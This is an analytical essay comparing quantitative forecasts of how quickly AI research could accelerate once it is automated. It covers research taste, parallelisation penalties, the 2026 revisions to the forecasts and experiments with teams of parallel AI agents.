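The last row is roughly the level of the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). No person is near that level, so the value of 51 comes entirely from extending the human curve. The full model also caps taste, which flattens the curve, but the developers consider the simple version a good approximation around the human range.

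The rate of improvement, m, is the most important input for takeoff. The developers based it on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. Their factor of 1.8 for a tenfold increase in effective compute is lower than the 4 in Davidson and Houlden's model and the 2.2 from Davidson's corrected check. However, it includes only gains from better taste, not any from running more copies.

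#### How AI replaces human judgement

AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses, and T is the average over the AI and the people who remain. At first this makes little difference, because the people AI replaces were contributing the least. If each researcher's place goes to whichever has better taste, the person or the AI, the lognormal distribution gives these averages:

| AI's position on the human scale | Researchers surpassed | Average taste, relative to no AI |
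|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the median | 2% | 1.001 |
| 1 below | 16% | 1.02 |
| At the median | 50% | 1.12 |
| 1 above | 84% | 1.46 |
| 2 above | 98% | 2.1 |
| 3.1 above | 99.9% | 3.4 |

Average taste rises by less than 2 percent when AI taste improves from two standard deviations below the median to one below, but by 47 percent when it improves from one above to two above. After that, AIs hold almost every place, and average taste rises by about 53 percent with each standard deviation, as fast as AI taste. A laboratory could therefore see little benefit from automated judgement for years and then a rapid increase, even if AI had improved steadily throughout.

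The reader who summarised the model doubted that a plain average describes a real laboratory. The best few people can set the direction for everyone else, so they probably contribute more than their share of the headcount. The developers agreed, and said they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more realistic version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls. It might also allow people and AIs to choose experiments better together than either would alone, which the current model does not allow.

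If the best researchers already guide everyone's work, average research taste starts higher, and AI adds even less until its taste is close to theirs. This would affect the years around full automation much more than the years after it, when AI makes all the choices.

### When better taste alone makes progress accelerate

The developers use the term taste-only singularity for a feedback loop in which better taste, with no help from coding or additional compute, makes each doubling of the pace of research take less time than the last. The condition follows from two of the equations. Suppose AI has replaced all the human researchers, and that coding labour, training compute and experiment compute are all fixed. Effective compute then rises only through software, so taste is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the growth law gives

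growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Each doubling of software raises taste by m doublings, which speeds up research, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows research by β doublings. The ratio m/β corresponds to r, the returns to software research in Davidson and Houlden's model, and has the same threshold of 1.

In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the ratio is 0.79 and progress slows down. Each doubling of software takes about 5 percent longer than the one before. The developers report the change for each doubling of the progress multiplier instead, which takes 1/m, or about four, doublings of software:

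next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

With the median values, 2^(1.27 − 1) is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling of the multiplier took six months, the second would take about seven and the third nearly nine.

The uncertainty around the median includes both outcomes, and in 38 percent of the simulations m is greater than β and a taste-only singularity occurs. Even then, the acceleration can't exceed the rate it would have if ideas never became harder to find (β = 0), when each doubling would take half as long as the last. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would take only twice as long as the first one, so a model with this limit can still produce a very fast takeoff.

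These calculations leave out the upper limit on taste. The developers say that it usually slows progress only somewhat before AI reaches superintelligence.

### Why the forecast is slower than AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast did not calculate taste separately, but it implied that each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17 percent of the new model's simulations accelerate that quickly from taste alone.

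The change comes mainly from how fast AI's research taste improves. Both forecasts explicitly estimated how much better the best researchers are than the median, and the new model's assumption about ideas getting harder to find if anything favours fast progress. In the earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland did not estimate AI's rate of improvement in taste directly, but worked backwards from a guess about how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Historical data on other skills are a better basis than that guess, although research taste may improve faster or slower than those skills.

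The full takeoff slows down less than the taste calculation would suggest, because the new model also includes growth in computing power. In 38 percent of simulations, AI gets from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI) at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity is also 38 percent, but that is a separate result. Very slow takeoffs are also rarer, since a lab whose software progress is slowing can still add chips.

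Lifland expects a somewhat faster takeoff than his simulations show. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to ASI within three years from the simulated 43 percent to 60 percent. His main reason was that AI could also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when AI would automate coding.

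### Fast progress without a singularity

Progress can still be fast in a run that misses the condition for a taste-only singularity. In one run that Ryan Greenblatt examined, which narrowly misses the condition, the progress multiplier rises from 24 to 270 in the year after AI fully automates research. AI gets from SAR to TED-AI, which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in slightly less than a year.

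Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast used almost the same multipliers, 25 for SAR and 250 for SIAR, and had AI go from the first to the second in 0.3 years. Greenblatt's example is slower, but it still fits a little over two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into one year. A multiplier in the hundreds produces only this much progress because people working alone would be making very slow progress by then.

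Growth in computing power helps explain why such a run is fast. If m/β is 0.79, the formula in Davidson's speed-up calculator implies that the feedback loop would eventually multiply the effect of growing computing power on the pace of software progress by about 4.7. The full effect takes a long time to build up, and the upper limit on taste may stop the buildup early.

#### Greenblatt's objection

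Greenblatt suspects that even this trajectory is modestly too slow, because the model effectively ignores the speed and number of AI researchers outside coding. In the equations, T depends on how good AI's judgement is, not on how many copies are choosing experiments or how fast they think. In the model, a laboratory with a million copies of a SAR therefore chooses experiments exactly as well as one with a thousand. The additional copies contribute only coding labour, whose value has a ceiling.

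This choice makes a large difference for the laboratories from the first section. In laboratory B, AI does 900 times as much work as the people it replaced, at the same quality. If all of that work counts as coding labour, experiment throughput rises by a factor of only about 2.9 with a ceiling of 20, and by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 across the developers' range. Davidson and Houlden's growth law gives a speed-up of 15 for the same laboratory, and their own median is 8. In laboratory C, where the AI researchers are as good as the best person, taste adds a further factor of 3.4, for a total of about 10.

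Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier work included the effect that Greenblatt finds missing here. One of their estimates for the SAR in AI 2027 included a factor of 2 to 8 for choosing experiments better by thinking more. They did not trust the total from that method, but the new model implies a factor of 1, which is hard to defend because AI copies could compare many more proposals before using any chips, or study past results in greater detail.

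Greenblatt also points out that a laboratory with abundant labour and scarce compute would change what it works on. It could favour theory, or methods that researchers can test with little compute. The throughput formula leaves out this shift, because it assumes that the trade-off between labour and compute stays as it is today. Lifland gives the same omission as one of his reasons for expecting a slightly faster takeoff than the model's forecast.

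One reply to Greenblatt was that Davidson and Houlden's model has the opposite weakness. Its formula lets labour replace experiment compute without limit, so a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress with one chip. On this view, the AI Futures Model is the better guide to the immediate speed-up from automation because it represents the shortage of compute in more detail. This is a good reason to put a ceiling on coding, but it doesn't justify treating research taste as independent of the amount of thinking. A model could keep the ceiling and still let more thinking improve the choice of experiments, up to a point.

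The model also leaves out bottlenecks in serial speed, because it assumes that experiment compute is what limits research. Kokotajlo has said that he wants to think more about these bottlenecks. A chain of dependent steps could take months even in a laboratory with plenty of chips, and the fastest simulated takeoffs would then be too fast. The model's omissions therefore do not all bias it in the direction Greenblatt objects to.

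### Changes to the model in 2026

The first revisions concerned when AI would automate coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original model had set this date by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In August, the developers added two alternative methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers).

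In his version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Raising the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates.

Two other changes in August affected what happens after full automation. First, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run of the leading model. Previously, a better algorithm improved the AI researchers as soon as they discovered it. Now the laboratory has to train a model with it first, which slows takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had found that shortening training runs made almost no difference to their results, but fewer of their simulations had takeoffs fast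 enough for this change to matter.

The second change raised the value of taste. P-Zero Research, a group that tests AI's research taste, had shared early results with the developers. These led Lifland to increase his estimates of how fast AI taste improves (the "slope") and how much better the best researchers are than the median. Brendan Halstead, another of the developers, used the same results for his first set of estimates. Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because they were already high.

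The exponent m is proportional to the slope multiplied by the logarithm of the best researcher's advantage. If β and Lifland's other inputs stay at their December medians, the forecasters' estimates have these approximate effects:

| Estimates | Taste slope | Best researcher relative to median | Change in each doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
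| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

The developers' own estimates of the slope therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. They differ by less than a third, but that difference determines whether taste alone makes progress speed up or slow down in the median case.

Halstead also corrected his simulations by hand for what the model omits. He limited the length of some takeoffs to account for AI speeding up chip production. In a quarter of cases, he set a minimum of six months from automated coder to TED-AI, to allow for serial bottlenecks that the equations might leave out.

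#### The surprise of November 2026

The largest revision followed METR's report on the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic, in which METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

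The developers responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for SAR is February 2027. AI taste had usually reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026, so it had little of the human range left to cover. The dates are later if the simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the trend leading to the larger effect in November then looks less steep.

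Lifland and colleagues also extended the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, assuming no further acceleration from automation. This gives SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. All the developers now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

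The February date deserves less confidence than the later ones. Selecting the few simulations that fit a surprising observation works well if the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. If the equations are wrong, the selected simulations may have extreme inputs that compensate for the error, and those inputs will distort the rest of the forecast. The developers say that their model was wrong and that they haven't reached a strong conclusion about why. The straight-line extrapolations are cruder, but they don't depend on the same equations for the effects of automation.

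Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's progress accelerated but disputes the conclusion about superintelligence. The model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as another milestone in AI research. That step might instead require slow-to-collect data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about whether it does. The model's developers had already described their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough, so neither the model nor the new observation gives this part of the forecast much support.

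Tadepalli also considers growth in experiment compute a likely cause of the acceleration. In the model's terms, Anthropic may have increased its experiment throughput by adding chips, and automated coding and better taste may have contributed less than METR supposed. The developers chose their simulations to match an acceleration caused by AI. If chips caused much of it, those simulations start with AI researchers that are too good and reach SAR too early.

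## Keeping number, speed and quality apart

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tracks two skills, coding and research taste, and in its equations extra copies and faster thinking help only with coding. Ryan Greenblatt objected to the model leaving out their effect on research taste. His *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) assumes a given amount of progress, measured in effective compute, and estimates the workforce a laboratory would then have, with separate figures for number, speed and quality.

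By this estimate, each time better algorithms multiply effective compute by ten after full automation, a laboratory gets:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold better rank among human professionals

Greenblatt considers the estimate speculative, and a laboratory could choose a different mix of the three.

### Ranks beyond first place

Going from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt suggests that every tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of progress, at least for someone already in the top quarter of the profession.

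An ordinary ranking stops at first place, so Greenblatt extends it by imagining ten Earths, each with its own best engineer. The best of those ten is a tenfold improvement on the best engineer on one Earth, and the best from a hundred Earths is a further tenfold improvement. Greenblatt intends each step to be as large as the step from tenth place to first.

A researcher's rank shows how rare their ability is but not how valuable their work is. The best researcher among the populations of ten Earths might speed up a laboratory enormously or hardly at all, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how much progress a researcher of a given rank would add.

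### Six orders of magnitude

Greenblatt's median estimate is that a laboratory going as fast as possible would gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after full automation, or about five years of AI progress at the recent pace. The starting workforce is 20,000 AI copies, each working at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth best AI research scientist in the world. The factor of 50 is the product of four guesses, rounded down: 3 for working all hours, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination and 2 for handing easy steps to a cheaper, faster model.

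| | At full automation | Six orders of magnitude later |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed of each | 50 times human | 200 times human |
| Copies multiplied by speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best person | best of 10 million Earths |
| Rank in similar professions | 100th best person | best of 1 million Earths |

Greenblatt rounded these figures up. Six triplings multiply the number of copies by 729, which becomes 1,000 in the table. Total labour grows about 2,800-fold before rounding and 4,000-fold after.

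The rounding matters much less than the uncertainty in the estimate of six orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's middle 50 percent range is 2.5 to 12 orders of magnitude. At 2.5, the same conversion gives about 310,000 copies at 87 times human speed, each as good as the best of about 180 Earths. At 12, it gives about 11 billion copies at 730 times human speed.

In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt gave a similar median of four or five years of progress in the first year. Five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, because better algorithms would have to make up for the computing power the laboratory had no time to add. He compared this to going from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5 in a year.

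Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's conversion to illustrate their own results. Six years of progress at the recent pace would turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones at 120 times human speed. (The starting point is slightly better than their ASARA, which only matches the people it replaces.)

They measure the gain in quality in steps, where one step is the gap between the median technical employee of a leading AI company and the top expert. They assume that the median employee is about the 1,000th best in the world, so one step is three orders of magnitude in rank. Six orders of magnitude of effective compute improve rank by eight orders of magnitude, which is 2.7 steps. Each of the 30 million researchers would therefore be almost three times as far above the top expert as the top expert is above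 the median employee.

The rank scale also lets them compare their model with AI 2027. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is two steps, or a millionfold improvement in rank, above the best person, who is perhaps a hundredfold above ASARA. Getting from ASARA to SIAR therefore takes a 100-millionfold improvement, or about six years of progress. Their estimate of a one-in-five chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median depends on this conversion.

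### Standard deviations instead of ranks

Greenblatt suspects that the rank scale understates gains in ability above the human range. The best program for the board game Go that developers could build today might be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the first program to beat every human. If the gap is five orders of magnitude, the rank scale would rate the better program as equal to the best player from about 3 million Earths. Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player as good.

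He therefore prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, assuming that ability within a profession follows a bell curve. Each tenfold gain in effective compute then adds about 1.2 standard deviations, along with the same gains in number and speed. In a profession of 2 million people, standard deviations correspond to these ranks:

| Standard deviations above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 millionth |
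| 2 | 50,000th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | best of 2 Earths |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths |

Each further standard deviation is rarer than the last by a larger factor, so the standard-deviation and rank scales diverge quickly. Six orders of magnitude add 7.2 standard deviations, which takes AI from just below the best person to about 11 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, that is the best of more than 10^21 Earths, compared with the best of a million Earths on the rank scale. Greenblatt expects human variation to run out at seven to nine standard deviations because of the physical limits of the brain, and doesn't mean the bell curve literally. He uses it only to extend whatever causes the variation.

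The scales agree much better when gains in quality are measured in steps, each equal to the gap between the median employee and a top expert. In one of Greenblatt's examples, a company's few best researchers are 3 standard deviations above its median employee. A gain of 7.2 standard deviations is then 2.4 steps, close to the 2.7 that Davidson and Houlden get from ranks. If an estimate of research speed assigns a value to each step, the choice of scale will hardly affect it.

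#### Evidence for the rate

The figure of 1.2 comes from several comparisons between AI and people:

- GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The gap ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 in calculus.
- OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 standard deviation better than the model before at competitive programming and contest mathematics. Each probably had about ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as the last.
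- AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, improved by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training.
- Brain size is weakly correlated with IQ among people. Extrapolating that relationship gives 2 to 6 standard deviations for ten times the computation.

Greenblatt gives most weight to the evidence from language models, which points to a figure of about 1, and adjusts upwards for the other evidence. He also reasons that AI able to automate all of AI research is probably at a stage where extra compute brings larger gains, though he says he is sympathetic to a lower figure.

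The exam results are the most direct evidence, but they compare AI with ordinary test takers, and a standard deviation among school leavers may be quite different from one among AI researchers. A reader objected that the second comparison counts only reinforcement learning. If total effective compute grew less than tenfold between models, the gain per tenfold increase was larger than 1. Greenblatt agreed but expected the difference to be small, since reinforcement learning probably caused most of the improvement on those tasks.

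He also tried a method that doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, and then makes five years of progress in one year. It should advance by 2.5 more such steps, or 7.5 standard deviations. This is close to 7.2, but it depends on the assumption that the first step takes two years. In another of his examples that step takes the equivalent of three years, and the result falls to 1.7 steps, or 5 standard deviations.

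### Why a laboratory would improve all three

Greenblatt expects a laboratory to gain little by trying to put all of its progress into quality, because many algorithmic advances make AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable. A laboratory that ignored those advances might get 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations from each tenfold gain instead of 1.2.

That would be a bad trade in the other models. With the AI Futures Model's value of about 1.5 per standard deviation of taste, the extra quality would make research 4 to 9 percent more productive. The copies and speed that the laboratory gave up would have made research about 55 percent faster under Davidson and Houlden's exponents.

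Greenblatt gives other reasons. Some work benefits more from extra copies than from smarter ones. A laboratory that wants to train several generations of AI in a year needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models. The laboratory can also come close to having a model that is both fast and capable by combining a slow, capable model with a fast, weaker one.

The conversion covers only better algorithms, and extra chips would produce a different mix of number, speed and quality. The conversion also mostly excludes methods that make AI smarter but need much more compute to run. With those methods, a laboratory would have fewer copies than the table shows.

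### Serial labour equivalents

To estimate the pace of research, Greenblatt combines number, speed and quality into a quantity he calls serial labour equivalents. He imagines a company with about 3,000 human researchers that can run 15,000 AI copies, each as good as the best people and working at 60 times human speed. The increase in labour is

(15,000 / 600)^0.55 × 60 ≈ 350

Greenblatt accounts for quality by estimating that the company's 3,000 researchers accomplish only as much as 600 of the very best would, so each top researcher counts as five average ones. Measured in top researchers, the AI workforce is 25 times as large as the human one.

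The exponent of 0.55 is the parallelisation penalty, so 25 times as many people do only about 6 times as much useful work. Speed has no exponent because, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work.

Splitting the formula into its parts gives

number: (15,000 / 3,000)^0.55 = 2.4

quality: (3,000 / 600)^0.55 = 2.4

speed: 60

Greenblatt attributes most of the 350 to speed and quality, but in the formula quality contributes exactly as much as number, and speed contributes far more than either.

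The total of 350 covers only labour. Greenblatt gives labour and experiments equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden do, so he takes the square root of the total. Software progress would then be about 19 times as fast, close to his median of 15.

A thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland gives a similar figure. They imagine a company with 50 times the working time of a normal laboratory, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers, and guess that it would progress about 20 times as fast. They compare it with a slow company that has a fiftieth of the normal working time, a fifth of the staff and no researchers above the median. They argue that a normal laboratory would progress at least 10 times as fast as the slow company.

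The two companies also differ in the quality of their researchers, which complicates the comparison. The slow company loses its best researchers, while the fast one keeps them and brings everyone else up to their level. If a few excellent people set the direction for everyone, the slow company's loss is larger than the fast company's gain. This is a problem for any formula that describes a workforce by its average quality, including the one that converts 3,000 researchers into 600.

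The formula is also harder to use once AI is better than any person. Over six orders of magnitude, the growth in number and speed would multiply serial labour equivalents by 1,000^0.55 × 4, or about 180. To include the growth in quality, Greenblatt would need to say how many top researchers equal one AI that outperforms everyone on a million Earths, which is difficult because nobody has observed a researcher that good.

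### What one doubling is worth

The models use different units, so they are hard to compare directly. But each implies how much faster software would improve if a laboratory had twice as many AI researchers or if all of them worked twice as fast, with experiment compute held fixed in both cases.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and doubling the speed multiplies it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Greenblatt's formula gives 2^(0.55 × 0.5), or 1.21, for number and the same 1.41 for speed.

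For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a 30-fold increase in number has an effect of a factor of 3, and that a 30-fold increase in speed has an effect of a factor of 7. Thirty-fold is 4.9 doublings, so the factor for each doubling is 3^(1/4.9), or 1.25, for number and 7^(1/4.9), or 1.49, for speed.

The AI Futures Model has no comparable figures for research as a whole. If unlimited coding labour would make experiment throughput 20 times as high, the first doubling of coding labour raises throughput by about 13 percent. The gain from a doubling falls to 9 percent after coding labour has grown a thousandfold. The model takes the square root of parallel labour, so doubling coders' speed has the same effect as quadrupling their number. The first doubling of coding speed therefore raises throughput by about 28 percent.

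| Model | Twice as many researchers | Twice the speed | Best researchers instead of median ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.23 | 1.41 | about 8 (implied) |
| Serial labour equivalents | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.6 (compared with average researchers) |
| AI 2027 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 6.25, or 3.25 for taste alone |
| AI Futures Model | 1.13 (coding only) | 1.28 (coding only) | 3.7 (taste alone) |

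Apart from the AI Futures Model's, the estimates for number differ by only a few percent and those for speed by about 5 percent. In all of them, speed is more valuable than number. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the forecasters review one another's work and two of the models assume that labour and experiments have equal weight.

The uncertainty within each model is also much larger than the differences between the models' central estimates. Davidson and Houlden's range for the value of doubling the number of researchers is 1.11 to 1.52. Kokotajlo and Lifland's is 1.09 to 1.44, and they separately halve their total to account for lost diversity. If that loss counted against the number of copies, each doubling would be worth only about 1.09.

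### The value of a better researcher

The quality estimates are much further apart, partly because they measure different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 6.25 includes engineering skill. Their estimate of 3.25 for taste alone is the closest match for the AI Futures Model's 3.7.

Greenblatt's 1.6 is low partly because it starts from a real company's staff instead of all-median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure from the same starting point as Greenblatt's is 2.5. Serial labour equivalents would give 2.5 only if each top researcher counted as about 28 average ones instead of five. Because the penalty on number is so heavy, a moderate disagreement about progress implies a very large one about headcount.

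Davidson and Houlden don't set a value for the best researcher, but they think the best is worth much more than 30 average researchers, which implies a factor well above 2.8.

Greenblatt's conversion gives a more precise value. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each tenfold gain in effective compute makes research about 4 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, so six such gains make it about 4,000 times as fast. Having a thousand times as many copies accounts for a factor of 8, and running them at four times the speed accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 250 must come from quality. Spread over 2.7 steps from median to best, this works out to a factor of about 8 per step.

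The same method shows how much the models disagree about the workforce that Greenblatt expects after six orders of magnitude. These figures assume that the gains from number and speed don't shrink further, and that each step above the best human is worth as much as the step from median to best:

| Model | Gain from number and speed | Gain from quality |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 16 | about 250 |
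| AI 2027 | 21 | 23 for taste alone, 130 for all research skills |
| AI Futures Model | about 2 (coding only) | 33 (taste alone) |

Davidson and Houlden's model and AI 2027 differ by less than a third on the number of copies and their speed. Davidson and Houlden's figure for quality is about twice the higher AI 2027 estimate and 11 times the lower one. The AI Futures Model's quality estimate is closer to the lower AI 2027 estimate, but in that model, having 20 million copies at 200 times human speed contributes far less to research.

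## Whether more and faster AI researchers keep adding to progress

In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up software progress by 23 percent, whether the lab starts with a thousand of them or a billion. Greenblatt's serial labour equivalents have a similar property. Only the AI Futures Model has a ceiling, and it applies to coding. The workforces in these forecasts grow to tens of millions, far larger than any research group whose output anyone has measured. At that size, the researchers may run out of separate tasks or of chips to test their ideas on. Thinking faster may also stop helping if they spend most of their time waiting or learning.

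### The limit on dividing up the work

A constant exponent implies that a large enough workforce could achieve any rate of progress. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent, ten billion times as many researchers would improve software a thousand times faster. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, finds this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let more of them work at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

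Trammell therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelisation technology. It covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as the agent teams that Anthropic has developed. The scarcer of two quantities then determines how much research effort counts:

usable research effort = min(raw research effort, the most that current parallelisation technology can absorb)

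The growth law from the first section gives a simple version of his three cases. After full automation, with experiment compute fixed, research input rises in proportion to S^a, where S is the level of software and *a* is the weight of labour. Suppose that the ceiling on usable research rises in proportion to S^q. Once the ceiling takes effect,

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ × min(a, q) − β)

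If r, the returns to software research, is above 1, the outcome depends on q:

| How fast the ceiling rises | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | q ≥ a | Progress accelerates as it would without a ceiling |
| More slowly, but faster than ideas get harder to find | β/λ < q < a | Progress accelerates less |
| Just fast enough to offset harder ideas | q = β/λ | Progress continues at a constant rate |

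If the ceiling rises even more slowly, progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden's median values give an *a* of 0.5 and a β/λ of about 0.42. With these values, each doubling of software would have to raise the ceiling by 41 percent to leave their result unchanged, and by more than 33 percent for progress to accelerate at all. The two figures are close because their median r is only 1.2. At an r of 3.6, the top of their range, a rise of about 10 percent would be enough for progress to accelerate.

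If r is below 1, a ceiling changes little, because progress would not have accelerated anyway. Trammell concludes that past data can still rule out an intelligence explosion but can no longer show that one would happen.

The ceiling may also be too high to matter for a long time. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing up their work has. He also expects the ceiling to rise a lot, once, when AI replaces people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Suppose the ceiling is then 100 times the research input. If it never rose again, the laboratory would reach it after software had improved 10,000-fold. If it kept rising with q at 0.2, reaching it would take a five-million-fold improvement. With q at 0.4, it would take an improvement of 20 orders of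 magnitude, which is more than Davidson and Houlden think software could ever improve. The starting height of the ceiling therefore matters as much as how fast it rises, and nobody has measured either.

A permanent limit on how many AI researchers can do useful work would eventually constrain progress seriously. Tadepalli notes that in a standard model, a fixed population of AI researchers can't sustain even exponential growth, because ideas keep getting harder to find. The same is true of a growing population if only a fixed number can do useful work.

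### Experiments with up to a thousand agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The problem could be the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The experiment would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much that limit rises with better coordination tools. Several experiments in 2026 came close to this design.

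In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 copies of a small model 12 hours to work on each of 12 problems, including chip programming, machine learning and formal mathematics. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the copies worked alone, the first 20 produced 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 produced. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum, scored 27 percent higher on average than 100 copies working alone and beat them on 10 of the 12 problems.

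A single team of all 100 agents did worse than the ten small teams, which beat it by 8 to 30 percent on all four problems where Wang and colleagues tried it. On two of those problems, it also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. This result is less certain because they ran each large team only one to five times. The largest teams also had a forum index that listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped.

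For agents working alone, simple statistics explain most of the flattening. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises the square root only from 3.0 to 4.3. With a constant exponent of 0.6, the same hundredfold increase would multiply progress by 16. The comparison is loose because a score is not a rate of progress, but it suggests that a constant exponent overstates how much copies that don't coordinate add to progress.

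In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that larger groups of agents did better at rebuilding software. The agents had six hours to reproduce large programs from scratch, with no manager, and chose their own tasks. Across five programs, a single agent passed 19 percent of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 21 percent, 32 passed 27 percent and 128 passed 29 percent. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that.

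The same experiment gives a rough estimate of the parallelisation penalty. Groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed 30 percent of the pandoc tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints, respectively. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 0.6. This estimate is imprecise because the checkpoints are far apart. Research might have an even lower exponent, since it should be harder to divide up than rebuilding a program whose behaviour is already known.

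Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested AI agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip. The scores give the system's average percentile among the competitors:

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so eight agents were not measurably better than four. The scores may have levelled off because further improvements were hard to find, however many agents looked for them, rather than because of a limit on how many agents are useful at once. In the same table, eight agents working for three hours used as much chip time as one agent working for 24 and scored slightly higher, so dividing the work apparently didn't lower the score. Trammell warns that an experiment has to separate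 these two effects, which isn't possible with a problem on which the best groups run out of improvements.

Sharing results made a large difference in this experiment. When eight agents could not build on one another's solutions, they scored 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly better than a single agent.

The evidence on training language models, the task closest to AI research, is mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three problems but not on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model called nanochat. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that a group of agents did better than a single agent on nanochat training. The agents organised themselves into three teams, for the model's architecture, optimiser and training schedule, and found seven improvements of different kinds.

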